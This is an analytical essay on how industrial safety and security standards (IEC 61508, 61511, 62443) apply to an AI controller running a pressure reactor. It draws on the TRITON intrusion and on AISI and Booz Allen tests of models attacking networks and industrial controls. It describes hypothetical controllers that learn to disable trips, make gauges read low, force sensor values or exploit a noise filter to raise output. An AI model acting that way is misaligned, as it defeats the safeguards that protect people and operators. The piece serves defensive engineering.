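The warehouse owner wants the robot to ignore interruptions when deciding what to do, but the reactor's owner wants shutdowns to teach the controller to stay below 2.6 bar. A safely interruptible controller would not learn to disable the trip, but it would not learn to stay below the limit either. If output were highest at 2.9 bar, it would keep raising the pressure toward that level and triggering the trip. If this happened every week, the vessel would rupture almost as often as with a controller that waits for the trip to fail. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward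 function is already correct, so the owner would have to include the pressure limit in it.

### Where an AI differs from an operator

An inspector who finds a bypassed guard can ask the operator why they bypassed it. An AI system's incentives are harder to inspect, and its written reasoning can be misleading, as Anthropic found with its own models. However, the owner can measure part of the incentive from outside, using a simulator. Suppose the best simulated weekly output is 700 tonnes with the trip working and 760 with it disabled. The controller then stands to gain 60 tonnes a week by defeating the trip. If both figures are 700, the written objective gives it no reason to. This check cannot detect a goal the system picked up in training that differs from the written objective, so the owner also needs to test how the system behaves.

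A second objection is that lost production alone gives the controller a reason to prevent trips. Orseau and Armstrong cite an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give the agent a compensatory reward. If a shutdown loses 100 tonnes of production, the owner credits the controller with 100 tonnes. A credit of 90 would leave it a reason to prevent shutdowns, while a credit of 110 would give it a reason to cause them. The drawback of an exact credit is that shutdowns no longer discourage the controller from exceeding the limit.

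The owner could fix this by also imposing a penalty of, say, 200 tonnes on the controller whenever the pressure passes 2.6 bar, whether or not the trip fires. The penalty for crossing the limit is then the same with the trip working or disabled, so the controller gains nothing by disabling it. But the controller can now gain by making the pressure gauge read low. Arbital warns about this pattern, in which an incentive removed in one place tends to reappear somewhere else. The penalty therefore has to depend on a measurement the controller cannot influence.

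An optimizer's ability to make many more attempts is harder to deal with. Operators try a few tricks with objects at hand, and the definition of defeat in ISO 14119 reflects this. An optimizer with a simulator may try millions. High-level coding protects against an operator with a drawer of spare actuators, but a controller that could send codes to the switch over a network would try 1,000 codes in about 17 minutes at one a second.

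Removing the incentive to bypass an interlock helps because nobody has to predict the possible bypasses. If no bypass improves the score, the optimizer has no reason to choose one, however many it tries. But almost all of the incentive has to be removed. Few operators would spend 12 minutes on a bypass that saves one minute, whereas an optimizer comparing a million plans may choose a bypass for a gain of 0.1%. If the simulator misjudges some plans, a longer search is also more likely to find a bypass that is wrongly predicted to improve the score.

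The owner therefore still needs a trip that is hard to defeat, and should treat any attempt to defeat it as evidence that the controller still has an incentive to do so. Closing the gap the controller used would not remove that incentive, so engineers also need to find out what the controller stood to gain.

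## How deliberate attack entered the safety standards

Unlike an operator who tapes down a guard's switch to finish a job, an attacker wants the protection to fail and may work on it for months. Since 2010, the general safety standard has called for engineers to consider attackers when they list a plant's hazards, but it leaves nearly everything after that step to separate security standards. Its wording also fits an intruder better than an AI controller, which may get past a limit without malice, using only its normal permissions.

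Engineers distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on translating the two words into Chinese, repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's short definition that safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the system. The AI controller raises both concerns because it is part of the plant that could injure people and also part of the trip's surroundings.

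An attack can invalidate a safety calculation that was correct when engineers made it. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University explains how in the chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, using a heat-producing reactor as an example. An intruder could create a hazard by letting in more of the reacting liquid, or make a known hazard more frequent. If overheating that engineers expect once a year happened every day, the vessel might wear out early. The intruder could also stop the safety trip from acting by blocking its sensor signals or changing its program. An AI controller that already sets the feed could overheat the reactor without breaking into anything.

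### Recommendations in the general standard

In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which an assessor can insist on, and "should" marks a recommendation. Under clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-1:2010, which Ladkin's chapter reproduces, engineers "shall" determine the hazards of the plant and its controller under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" carry out a security threats analysis. Under clause 7.5.2.2, they "should" then analyse the vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. The notes refer to the security standard IEC 62443 for guidance on both.

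The reactor's owner would therefore have to record that someone might raise the pressure on purpose. On a strict reading of the standard, the owner would not have to find out how.

The other parts add little. Part 2, on hardware, has no clause on security. Part 3, on software, calls for a description of any security measures the supplier has taken, which does not apply to a supplier who took none. Ladkin concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve security.

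For an AI controller, the opening of clause 7.4.2.3 is more useful than its wording on attack. "All reasonably foreseeable circumstances" is broad enough to include a controller that learns to run the reactor above 2.6 bar, and tests like AISI's make it hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable. But the recommendation to analyse threats depends on malevolent or unauthorised action, and a controller that opens the feed valve is authorised to do so and may not be malevolent. An engineer could therefore list the hazard without ever analysing which weaknesses in the trip the controller might find.

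### Requirements for process plants

The process-plant standard, IEC 61511-1:2016, is stricter. Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. The plant owner has to describe the devices covered, the threats that could exploit their weaknesses, and the likelihood and consequences of a security event, and then determine what further risk reduction the plant needs. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to have "the necessary resilience" against the identified risks. Both clauses are still current, because the set of documents that IEC issued in February 2026 contains the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment.

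Other clauses limit who can change the trip. Anyone altering its program or bypassing it for maintenance has to go through an interface with access protection. The standard also restricts "forcing", which means making the logic use a typed-in value instead of the sensor's reading. If a technician forces the pressure to 2.0 bar, the trip can't respond to an actual pressure of 2.7 bar until someone removes the forced value. The standard forbids forcing while the trip is in service unless it is covered by procedures and access controls, and calls for an announcement or alarm when it happens.

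The threats in clause 8.2.4 include intentional attacks and unintended events caused by human error. An optimizer that discovers how to force a sensor value fits neither description well. However, the assessment may cover the controller as well as the trip, so the clause allows a careful owner to list the controller as a possible source of threats, though nothing in it prompts the owner to do so.

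"Necessary resilience" also has no numerical target. The owner knows that the pressure vessel needs a risk reduction of 150 and can check a calculation against that figure, but has no comparable way to tell when the trip is resilient enough, although IEC 62443 does grade protection by security level.

Ladkin judges that the clauses in both standards do not suffice. He thinks they would not eliminate four weaknesses that the British institute Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room. In 1992, a contractor working remotely from an infected computer loaded malicious software into a plant, even though the connection was well protected. Elsewhere, engineers had left factory passwords in place, or nobody had documented a connection to the internet.

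He leaves the detailed demonstration to the reader "as an exercise", but it might not always succeed for the process-plant standard. A competent assessment under clause 8.2.4 ought to find an undocumented internet connection, and clause 11.2.12 would then require the owner to deal with it. His criticism is stronger where the standard demands a control without saying what would make it work. It requires access control, for instance, but gives no guidance on who should have access. Some owners might give access to the plant's security guards. Guards who patrol in pairs can watch each other, but one may not be able to see what the other is doing at a keyboard.

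This problem is worse with an AI controller. If the owner gives it an engineer's account so it can tune the plant, every action it takes through that account passes the access check.

### A gap between two machinery documents

The machinery standard IEC 62061 excludes specific security measures, though its 2021 edition added a subclause that refers to security requirements. The standard refers readers to IEC TR 63074, a 2019 technical report that IEC replaced in 2023 with a technical specification, TS 63074. The specification identifies the parts of IEC 62443 relevant to a machine's safety functions.

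TS 63074 deals with intentional malicious actions and defines an attack as an assault that "derives from an intelligent threat". It does not consider rewiring, swapped components or foreseeable physical bypass, and it refers readers to standards such as ISO 14119 for preventing physical manipulation. This sensibly separates the operator who bypasses an interlock with tape, covered by ISO 14119, from the network intruder covered by TS 63074.

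An AI controller can bypass an interlock in a way that is neither defeat nor malicious attack. Suppose the controller of a packaging machine finds a setting that makes the logic treat an open guard as closed, and uses it because the machine then stops less often. The definition of defeat requires the use of a hand or a readily available object, and nobody used either. Nobody acted maliciously.

The measures in TS 63074 could still help, since a network that blocks commands from the controller to the safety logic does so whatever their purpose. The omission matters more earlier, when engineers decide what to protect against. An engineer could work through both documents without considering the controller as a threat.

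### Assuming that security works

Safety and security teams have to divide the work. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. As a technical report, it contains only recommendations.

The report's central idea is a "security environment", a set of countermeasures that surrounds and protects the safety functions. The report's first guiding principle is that engineers should evaluate these functions assuming the countermeasures work. According to the OPC Foundation, the OPC safety protocol, which does not cover forged messages, likewise calls for "an appropriate security environment" in the finished plant.

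Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, accepts recommending effective countermeasures but strongly objects to assuming they are in place. Thomas (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, objects that the technical report defines the security environment as one that ensures protection, which he compares to defining a "magic money tree". The definition rules out any weakness that could affect safety, but doesn't help anyone build such an environment or prove that they have one.

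The reactor shows how much can depend on the assumption. With the single-channel trip, the calculated hazard frequency is 0.0005 ruptures a year. Suppose that once in a hundred years, on average, an intruder gets past the countermeasures, disables the trip and drives up the pressure. This adds 0.01 a year:

0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.0105

The vessel would then rupture about once in 95 years instead of once in 2,000. Adding a second channel that runs the same program would lower the calculated part to 0.000028 but leave the 0.01 unchanged, so the vessel would still rupture about once in 100 years. An owner who looked only at the safety calculation might buy the second channel and leave the larger risk unaddressed.

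There is still a reasonable case for the principle. The rate of one intrusion in a hundred years is invented, and a safety engineer has no failure records from which to estimate a better one. The engineer can instead state the result conditionally, as a risk reduction factor of 200 as long as nobody has altered the trip. Somebody else then has to show that the condition holds, and the owner can see that the figure depends on it.

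The two teams may also misunderstand each other's documents. TR 63069 includes a table of 12 terms with more than one definition. Ladkin counted about 60 such terms in IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, and judged that around half had moderately or significantly different definitions. In a later paper, *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020), he calls the report's notion of a security environment too strong and its security-risk analysis incomplete.

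### The third edition of IEC 61508

While TR 63069 was being prepared, the committee responsible for IEC 61508 was deciding how its next edition should treat security. Several national committees had asked for a fuller treatment. Ladkin proposed changing "should" to "shall" in two places, and requiring that security requirements address the vulnerabilities found and that the plant meet those requirements. A competing proposal would have removed security from the standard altogether, including from the hazard analysis. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* (2019) could understand the wish to avoid writing another security standard, and preferred the middle position of the car industry's ISO 26262, which addresses how safety and security interact but goes no further into security.

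The committee draft of IEC 61508 Edition 3 went out for comment in October 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*), and a draft for voting followed in February 2025. According to IEC's summary, the new edition still limits its normative requirements for malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis phase. For the rest, it refers readers to IEC 62443 and TR 63069.

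The February 2025 draft was somewhat firmer. If an assessment identified a reasonably foreseeable security risk, IEC's draft scope called it "essential" to take protective measures in all relevant phases of the system's life. The later summary doesn't include this sentence.

Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue entry still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition, with its two uses of "should", remains in force.

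The new edition also clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence by sorting software into technology classes. Under the 2025 draft, class I software can follow the standard as it is. Class II software must also meet the requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. The draft makes no such provision for class III software, although engineers may still apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it.

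This scheme would apply to the reactor if the owner replaced the trip's comparison with a neural network that predicts a runaway from many readings. The owner would then have to establish the network's class before claiming SIL 2 for the trip. If the trip stays a simple comparison and the AI system only runs the plant, the classes don't affect the trip, because they apply only to AI inside a safety function and not to an AI system that the function has to constrain.

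TS 22440 does cover that second arrangement, in which conventional safety functions keep a system with AI safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. An earlier ISO/IEC technical report, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the same use. TS 22440 may therefore include requirements for a trip that guards an AI controller. A draft of its third part, which contains examples, was still in committee in April 2026.

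How it will treat a controller that searches for gaps is less clear. BSI, the British standards body, mentions in its description of the series general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That wording treats the AI system as the target of an attack, but an owner also needs guidance on what to do when the AI system itself threatens the trip.

### The TRITON intrusion

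In 2017, intruders altered the safety system of an industrial plant in the Middle East, using malware best known as TRITON or TRISIS. They targeted a Triconex safety controller made by Schneider Electric. A safety controller is the part of the safety system that contains the logic that determines when to shut the process down. Manufacturers design such equipment to the IEC 61508 family of standards.

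An unexpected shutdown of the plant exposed the intrusion, according to an alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017). The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported that the safety controllers had shut the process down after a check found a mismatch between the programs on their redundant processors. The intruders apparently had not meant to cause the shutdown. If the alteration had gone smoothly, it might have stayed in place until someone inspected the program or the plant needed the protection.

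The Triconex controller has a physical key switch with a "run" mode, which blocks changes to its program, and a "program" mode, which allows changes by an engineer or anyone else who reaches the controller over the network. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by Dragos, another security company, found that the switch had been in program mode while the plant was operating. Run mode would have made manipulation much less likely. Schneider Electric instructed owners never to leave a controller in program mode, to remove the key, and to display an alarm whenever the switch was in that position.

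Neither Dragos nor the Canadian alert explains why the key was in that position. Leaving it there saves engineers a walk to the cabinet for each change, much as a spare actuator saves an operator from having to close the guard. If convenience was the reason, one person's shortcut gave the intruders their opportunity, and a risk assessment that treated defeat and attack separately could have missed the combination.

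In March 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others broke into a refinery outside the United States between May and September 2017, and that their software set off two emergency shutdowns. Prosecutors also allege that the techniques were designed to enable physical damage later. The attribution rests on what prosecutors believe they can prove.

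### Three processors and one program

The controller had three processors, which is a strong defence against random failure. Dragos describes how all three run the same logic and vote on the output in every cycle. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Suppose that each processor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong answer because of a hardware fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

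3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million.

Suppose an intruder raises the pressure limit in the reactor's program from 2.6 bar to 3.5 bar on all three processors. At 2.7 bar, each processor compares the pressure with the new limit and votes to keep the feed valve open. The hardware works as designed, yet the interlock is certain to fail at this pressure. This is a common-cause failure, but the β that engineers assign to shared hardware faults does not include it.

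Voting can detect a difference between processors, and FireEye's account of the 2017 shutdown suggests that this helped. But the protection depended on the intruders making a mistake. Detecting the same change in every processor requires comparing the program with something the intruders could not alter, such as a signed copy stored elsewhere.

The US agency ICS-CERT, quoted in the Canadian alert, noted that a degraded safety system will not make a correctly working process misbehave, but that the software could be very damaging when combined with an attack on the process itself. In the reactor, where something drives the pressure past the limit once in ten years, disabling the trip for six months would create about a 5% chance of a rupture in that time. If the intruder could also raise the pressure, the chance would be close to 100%. Physical protection such as a bursting disc might still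 prevent a rupture.

### What a controller has that the intruders lacked

TRITON shows that capable outsiders will attack a safety system and can change it, even when the equipment meets the functional safety standards. It also shows how little may separate a safety system from the rest of a plant. Dragos observes that safety equipment is isolated in theory but often has more connections than owners realise, added for convenience. However, one incident isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks happen, and Dragos considered this one hard to repeat because each safety system is set up for its own process.

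That difficulty protects a plant much less against its own controller. According to Dragos, intruders who want to cause physical damage need to know where in the process a missing safeguard would lead to an uncontrolled state, and they probably cannot learn this by network espionage alone. An AI system that runs the reactor learns how the pressure responds to the feed as part of its job. It also already controls the feed valve, which is the half of the attack that ICS-CERT said was missing.

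The case provides no evidence about whether a controller would try to alter its safety system. The intruders set out to do so and wrote software for that purpose. A controller optimizing for output would have to discover the option during its search and find that it improved its results, as some agents did in software tests. It might not need malicious software if the owner had given it access to the engineering workstation.

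Some defenses against intruders also work against an AI system, even though the two have different motives. Run mode blocks both from changing the program if they can only send commands over a network, because changing the mode requires turning a key in a locked cabinet. Run mode would not stop the AI system from exploiting a flaw already in the program, such as the noise filter that ignores a fast rise in pressure.

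## What IEC 62443 adds, and where its picture of the attacker fits an AI controller

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for protecting industrial control systems against interference, and the functional safety standards refer to it for most of what they don't cover about attacks. It describes how the reactor's owner can separate the trip from the rest of the plant's network and decide how strong that separation should be. However, it grades the strength by the kind of intruder the owner expects, and an AI controller doesn't have to intrude because it already has an account and permission to move the feed valve.

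### Zones and conduits

IEC develops the series jointly with a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). Different parts address plant owners, firms that install and maintain control systems, and product suppliers.

Engineers applying IEC 62443 divide a plant into zones by grouping equipment according to risk. A conduit connects two or more zones. Part 3-2 (IEC, 2020) defines it as a logical grouping of communication channels that share the same security requirements, so one conduit may contain several cables or network links. The owner assesses the risk for each zone and conduit, then sets a target level of protection for it.

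Part 3-2 also lists equipment to keep in separate zones. It separates business computers from control equipment, and has separate entries for safety-related equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices, and devices that connect through outside networks. A technician's laptop would therefore not share a zone with the reactor's trip.

Zones save money as well as limiting damage. If six of a site's 200 networked devices belong to the trip, the owner can give those six the strictest protection without paying for it on the other 194.

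### Security levels

The target is a security level (SL). *The Essential Guide To ISA IEC 62443*, by Waterfall Security, a company that sells industrial security products, sets out the levels by the attacker that each is meant to withstand:

| Level | Misuse | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Accidental | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Few | General | Low |
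| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to industrial control | High |

SL 1 covers a technician who plugs a cable into the wrong socket, and SL 2 covers a former employee who tries an old password. The TRITON intruders wrote software for a particular make of safety controller, so they fall under SL 3 or SL 4.

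The owner works with three kinds of security level. The target level (SL-T) comes from the risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product can provide when set up properly, and the achieved level (SL-A) is what the installed system provides. The achieved level can be far below the capability level, as in the TRITON attack, where the key switch had been left in the wrong position.

A zone's level is more precisely a list of seven numbers, one for each of the standard's "foundational requirements":

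1. Identification and authentication control: the system establishes which person, program or device is connecting.
2. Use control: each of them can do only what its permissions allow.
3. System integrity: nobody can alter messages, programs or data unnoticed.
4. Data confidentiality: nobody without permission can read protected information.
5. Restricted data flow: information passes between zones only where the plant needs it to.
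6. Timely response to events: the system records security events and alerts people who can act on them.
7. Resource availability: the system keeps working under overload and recovers after a failure.

IEC gives SL = (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) as one example. A zone with these levels needs strong protection against impostors and altered data but only weak protection of secrets. An engineer might well choose similar levels for the trip, since a competitor who learns the reactor's pressure does much less damage than an intruder who can change the reading.

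### Rules that apply at every level

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the permissions its task requires. A production planner who needs to see the reactor's output gets an account that can read the output and nothing else.

Another rule is meant to keep security measures from creating hazards. IEC (2013), the text of part 3-3, explains that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures, and that ordinary office security measures often can. For example, many office computers lock an account after several wrong passwords. On a control-room screen, this could lock out an operator who repeatedly mistypes a password while the reactor is overheating.

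The rule also limits how long a security check may delay the trip. The feed valve has to close within two seconds. If the valve takes 1.5 seconds to close, half a second remains for the transmitter, the logic and any check that the pressure signal is genuine. A check that normally takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes a full second would make the trip more secure, but the valve would sometimes close too late.

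Old equipment often cannot meet a requirement directly, so the standard accepts compensating countermeasures. If the trip's logic unit is too old to verify who is connecting, the owner can put a newer device in front of it to do that check.

Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop their products, from security requirements through design, coding and testing to handling defects and patches. It resembles systematic capability in IEC 61508, because both set conditions on the quality of the work when nobody can calculate how many mistakes remain. Part 4-2 sets technical requirements for the products. Draft amendments from 2026 would adapt both parts to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components.

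### Why a security level is not a probability

Safety integrity levels and security levels both run from 1 to 4, but SL 2 does not mean the same degree of protection as SIL 2. SIL 2 requires a PFDavg between 0.001 and 0.01, while security levels have no corresponding numerical range. *Security levels*, documentation from the controller platform PLCnext, describes the level as a degree of confidence that a system is free of vulnerabilities and works as intended, and calls it a "qualitative degree of security".

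Suppose an owner nonetheless decides that the security around the trip has a failure probability of 0.005, the same as the trip's hardware, and multiplies the two:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

This would be a risk reduction of 40,000. The multiplication is wrong even if the second 0.005 is right, because it describes a plant in which both things have to fail before the vessel ruptures. In fact either is enough, since a trip that an intruder has disabled is as useless as one with a stuck valve. The probabilities therefore add up:

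0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01

So the trip's risk reduction falls from 200 to 100, and the owner has overstated it 400-fold. The actual risk may be higher still, because an intruder who disables the trip can also choose to raise the pressure.

Research also cannot supply the missing number permanently, because it depends on who attacks. Countermeasures might stop 99% of attempts by unskilled intruders but only 10% of attempts by skilled ones. If one attempt in a hundred comes from a skilled intruder, about 2% of all attempts succeed. If half do, about 45% succeed, with no change to the plant. Software testing has the same difficulty with the operational profile, except that attackers can change the mix in response to the defences.

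### Attackers or consequences

Waterfall Security argues that the levels should describe the consequences of an attack rather than the attacker. It compares a distillery that makes one batch of gin a year with a 600-megawatt gas-fired power plant. A successful attack might bankrupt the distillery, but one on the power plant could injure people, destroy turbines that take a long time to replace and cut off power to thousands of customers. These consequences are the same whether the attacker is a bored amateur or a state, so the power plant should have the higher level.

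*The Mental Miser of the OT Security World*, an article in Industrial Cyber, adds that the security levels have no direct link to risk reduction, which is awkward for the engineers who integrate the system because they design from a risk analysis. The article also finds inconsistencies between the definitions of target, capability and achieved levels.

Defenders of the standard can answer that the owner does have to consider consequences before setting the target level. Waterfall Security itself quotes part 1-1, which bases the target level on both the likelihood and the consequences of a compromise, and complains that many practitioners forget this paragraph. A white paper from an ISA alliance gives the simplified formula risk = consequence × likelihood. In the workflow of part 3-2, the owner determines the consequences of each threat, then its likelihood before countermeasures, and then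 sets the target level.

This answers the complaint that the standard ignores consequences, but the two scales still serve different purposes. The owner uses the consequences of a rupture to decide how much protection is worth paying for, and the attacker profile to determine what that protection has to withstand. If the owner chooses SL 3 because a rupture could kill someone, the equipment still has to resist an intruder with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control. Whether that helps against an AI controller depends on how much the controller resembles such an intruder.

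Waterfall Security also recommends a starting point that suits an AI controller better. The owner assumes that any processor in the control system could be made to misbehave, then asks which results would be unacceptable. The owner therefore has to consider the reactor's controller without first deciding whether it is malicious, compromised or just pursuing output. According to the same guide, the ISA committee was reconsidering the levels for a revision of part 3-3.

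### The reactor in two zones

The reactor's equipment can be divided into two zones. One contains the AI controller, its pressure and temperature sensors, and the control valves for feed and cooling. The other contains the entire trip (its own transmitter, logic and shut-off valve) and the workstation that engineers use to change its program. A single conduit links the zones and lets the controller read the trip's pressure measurement and detect whether the trip has fired.

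Part 3-3 states what a system must be able to do and leaves the design to engineers. The table shows one way to apply some of its requirements to the reactor's conduit.

| Requirement | On the conduit | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of programs and devices | Only the trip and the controller's gateway can connect, each with its own key | Another program posing as the controller |
| Authorization enforcement | The controller's account can read but not write | Raising the 2.6 bar limit, forcing a sensor value, bypassing or resetting the trip |
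| Communication integrity | Every message has an authentication code and a counter | Forged, altered or repeated readings |
| Input validation | The trip's side rejects anything except a correctly formed request to read | Malformed messages that could crash the logic |
| Zone boundary protection | The gateway passes the agreed messages and drops all others | Any connection from the controller to the engineering workstation |
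| Denial-of-service protection | The gateway limits the number of messages a second | Floods of requests that slow the logic down |
| Continuous monitoring | Refused messages raise an alarm | Long series of unnoticed attempts |

The trip must also work without the conduit. If the gateway fails or someone cuts the cable, the controller loses a reading, but the transmitter, logic and valve can still stop the feed. Otherwise a security device would be part of the safety function, and its failures would count towards PFDavg.

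Such a conduit could be worth more than a second channel. The earlier example assumed one intrusion in a hundred years that disables the trip and drives up the pressure, which brought the hazard frequency to 0.0105 ruptures a year. If the conduit stopped nine in ten of these intrusions, the frequency would be

0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015

or one rupture in about 670 years, compared with one in 95 without the conduit and one in 100 with a second channel instead. The figure of nine in ten is an assumption, and no security level would justify it.

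The conduit cannot control how the two zones affect each other through the vessel. When the controller opens the feed valve, the pressure rises, and the trip's transmitter measures it. The faulty noise filter ignores readings after a fast jump in pressure, so the controller could exploit it by opening the feed valve quickly, without sending the trip any messages. Part 3-2 defines conduits in terms of communication channels, so a drawing of the reactor's zones and conduits would not show this path.

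Input validation could even make the problem worse. The noise filter is a crude form of input validation, because it discards readings that look implausible. An engineer who added it to protect the trip against false signals would have created the flaw while satisfying a security requirement.

The low rating for confidentiality also needs reconsidering, because a controller with a copy of the trip's program can run it in a simulator to search for flaws. The trip's readings need little secrecy, so an owner might keep SL 1 for confidentiality on the conduit, which carries only readings, but choose SL 3 for the workstation that stores the program.

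### A controller with valid permissions

Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 defines cyber security as measures to protect a computer system "against unauthorized access or attack". The AI controller has authorised access, and its command to open the feed valve is not an attack in the ordinary sense. The controller's identity is genuine, the message is correctly formed, and use control permits its account to move the valve.

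The standard also covers authorised people, such as an employee who intentionally misuses an account. Its requirements for use control and least privilege limit what that person can do. Owners can apply both to the controller. If its account came with 40 permissions and it needs five, removing the other 35 may close off many routes to the trip. But the remaining five include permission to move the feed valve, which the controller needs to run the reactor.

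Permissions are a poor tool for this last problem. Opening the valve to 70% may be routine when the reactor is cool and dangerous when it is hot, but the command is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a permission check would have to measure temperature and pressure, which would make it a safety function. It would then need a reliable sensor and correct logic, like the trip it was meant to protect.

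The table of levels causes a different problem because it pairs accidental misuse with the least protection and raises means, resources, skills and motivation together. This simplification is sensible for people, because someone who crashes a system by accident has usually not spent weeks studying it. But an AI controller might exceed 2.6 bar with no wish to hurt anyone, which sounds like SL 1, and do so by a route that only an expert would have found. An engineer who rated the controller by its lack of malice would give the trip far too little protection.

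### How skilled current models are

AISI has measured attack skill with "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and on Cooling Tower, the industrial-control range, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 26% to 88% for the company network and about 7% to 65% for Cooling Tower.

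Both were easy targets in some respects. AISI describes its ranges at that time as small, undefended enterprise networks in which the attacker already had initial access. A result on them is weak evidence about a plant that has applied IEC 62443 carefully.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

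The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no people or AI systems responded to the attack, and some of Windows' built-in protections were disabled. A configuration error also let the models start closer to the target than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still regards the results as the minimum the models can do, and that more computing time or human help could improve them.

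Zero Energy simulates an office and research network, so it is only indirect evidence about a plant. The consultancy Booz Allen ran a more relevant test on a laboratory copy of a factory with real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives, including moving the arm, although they had to wait for human approval before any physical action. Firewalls and separation between network layers slowed the models, but they often found another route.

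This is the closest published result to a test of zones and conduits, and it is not encouraging. But the models relied heavily on default passwords, which a plant that meets the identification requirements should not have. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, and eight objectives in one laboratory don't establish a success rate.

Results on real software support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company working with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack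 on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

By the table's definitions, these models use sophisticated means. The evidence that they have skills specific to industrial control is weaker, but the score of 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen result suggest that they do. SL 2, which assumes simple means and general skills, is therefore too low for a frontier model with network access. Skill measurements cannot determine whether SL 3 is enough, because the table gives SL 3 and SL 4 attackers the same means and skills and distinguishes them by resources and motivation.

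All these tests gave the models tools for attacking a network. Their results would not apply to a controller that can only output a valve position ten times a second, even if the same model chose the position. The owner should therefore rate the combination of model, tools and connections, which may require SL 3 or SL 4 in one plant and a much lower level in another.

### What "resources" means for a model

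A human attacker's resources are mostly money, time and people. Help Net Security reports that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168 and took 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

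Such an attack thus costs less than many companies pay a consultant for a day, so a small budget no longer indicates a weak attacker. An owner who picked SL 2 on the assumption that nobody would spend much to attack a small chemical plant would have to reconsider.

Copies make this worse. Suppose that one attempt has a 30% chance of success, the rate Mythos Preview achieved on Cooling Tower. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

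1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Copies of one model probably get stuck in the same places, like programs with a shared fault, so the actual figure would be lower. But copies can also share what they find with copies at other plants, which a zone-by-zone assessment would not account for.

Speed matters for the sixth foundational requirement, timely response. Help Net Security reports that in one of Booz Allen's runs, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaking through the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone. An operator who usually needs half an hour to investigate an alarm would be too late to stop the model from acting there. The owner can instead let the gateway cut the connection automatically after, say, five refused messages. This is safe for the reactor, because the trip works without the conduit. Elsewhere, an automatic cut-off could interrupt an essential function, which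 the standard warns against.

### When an update changes the attacker

A target level stays in force until someone revises it, but the model may change in the meantime. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower when AISI tested it in April 2026. A later version of the same model completed it the following month. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability can happen without the release of a new model. An owner who had rated the controller in April and then accepted an update under the same product name would have had an outdated rating within weeks.

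The general trend is also fast compared with the life of a plant. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Suppose a plant reviews its security targets every three years. If the trend continued, the task length would grow between reviews by a factor of

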